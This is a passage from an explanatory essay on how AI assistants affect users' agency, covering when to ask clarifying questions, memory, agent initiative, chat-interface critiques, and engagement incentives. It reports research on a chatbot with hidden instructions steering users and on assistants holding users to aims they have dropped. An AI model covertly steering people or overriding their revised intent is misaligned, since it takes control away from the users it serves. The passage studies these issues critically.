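Here p is the chance that he would rather practise, b is how much he would gain by practising, and c is how much he loses by being interrupted. Suppose p is 20%, practising is worth 30 minutes of his time, and the question takes half a minute. Asking then gains him six minutes on average, far more than the time it takes. If he says he just wants the essays, p might fall to 1%. The expected gain is then 18 seconds, less than the 30 seconds the question takes, so asking before every essay would lose him more time than it gains.

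The assistant also needs a record of its September conversations with the bus driver. Without memory, or in a new account, it would answer just as the literal assistant does. But memory might also lead it to hold him to an aim he has dropped. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) examines whether people can revise an earlier direction they gave an assistant, and argues that the final say over its output isn't enough to give them control. The bus driver could reject every draft and still be unable to stop the assistant from treating him as a pupil.

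*ComBodied Agents* (2026) describes the general problem as calibrating how much an agent does. It can stay silent, inform, remind, challenge or step in. If it does too little, people go without support, and if it does too much, it becomes intrusive or makes them dependent. One of the paper's suggestions is to let users adjust how much initiative the agent takes. The bus driver could ask for a monthly reminder, so the assistant wouldn't have to guess.

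### Are chat interfaces the problem?

Some critics see the chat format itself as a problem, even if the chatbot behaves better. Ghosh and colleagues argue that older software showed the steps between a question and its answer. A spreadsheet's formulas, for example, make its assumptions explicit. A chatbot merges these steps into one fluent reply. It then often offers a choice of what to do next, but rarely signals that the reply itself can be disputed.

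In a spreadsheet for the bakery owner's buyout, for example, the interest rate has its own cell, and she can change it to see the effect. If she reads in a paragraph that she can't afford the loan, that conclusion may depend on the same rate, but the rate may not appear in the text. Ghosh and colleagues would like developers to put more effort into task-specific tools and into systems that people don't operate by conversation.

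The trial in Turkey complicates this argument. Both groups with AI used a chat interface built on the same model, but only the ordinary version lowered students' exam scores. The format can't be the whole cause if changing the chatbot's instructions and teaching materials made that much difference. Specialised tools are also harder to adapt to other jobs, as Dix's warning implies. The bakery owner would have needed separate programs for translation, letters and loans, and she might never have bought the one for loans.

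*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study whose corresponding author works at Google, found that daily chatbot users often linked their use over time to a greater sense of agency, or control over their lives, and that this feeling helped keep them using the tools. Ghosh and colleagues could reply that the feeling is the illusion they describe. According to the study, researchers need to examine both perceived agency and its material effects.

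In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), people talked for a month to Day, a human-like chatbot, and researchers then gradually showed them its hidden instructions and what it had inferred about them. The researchers concluded that control of the conversation emerged turn by turn, rather than simply resting with one side. They recommend that designers decide when a chatbot should disclose what it is doing, ask permission and hand back control. Companion-like chatbots are a special case, but these three steps would also suit a general assistant that starts steering someone towards a decision.

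Critics also doubt that companies will keep measures that make people use their products less. Claude's Reflect dashboard, for example, offers quiet hours but can also suggest new ways to use Claude, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic's new Claude Reflect is basically Spotify Wrapped crossed with Digital Wellbeing* (2026). Advertising strengthens the incentive to increase use, since people who stay longer see more advertisements. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised not to optimise for time spent there. The following month, Anthropic said that Claude would remain free of advertisements, partly because they give companies a reason to increase engagement.

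Subscriptions change a company's incentive to encourage dependence but don't remove it. A customer who pays a fixed price costs the company more with every message, which is why Anthropic capped its heaviest users. But the company still needs that customer to renew, and someone who can no longer write without the tool is likely to. Even a company with no interest in engagement would have a reason to drop some of these measures if it relied on user ratings, because people disliked the cognitive forcing functions that worked best.
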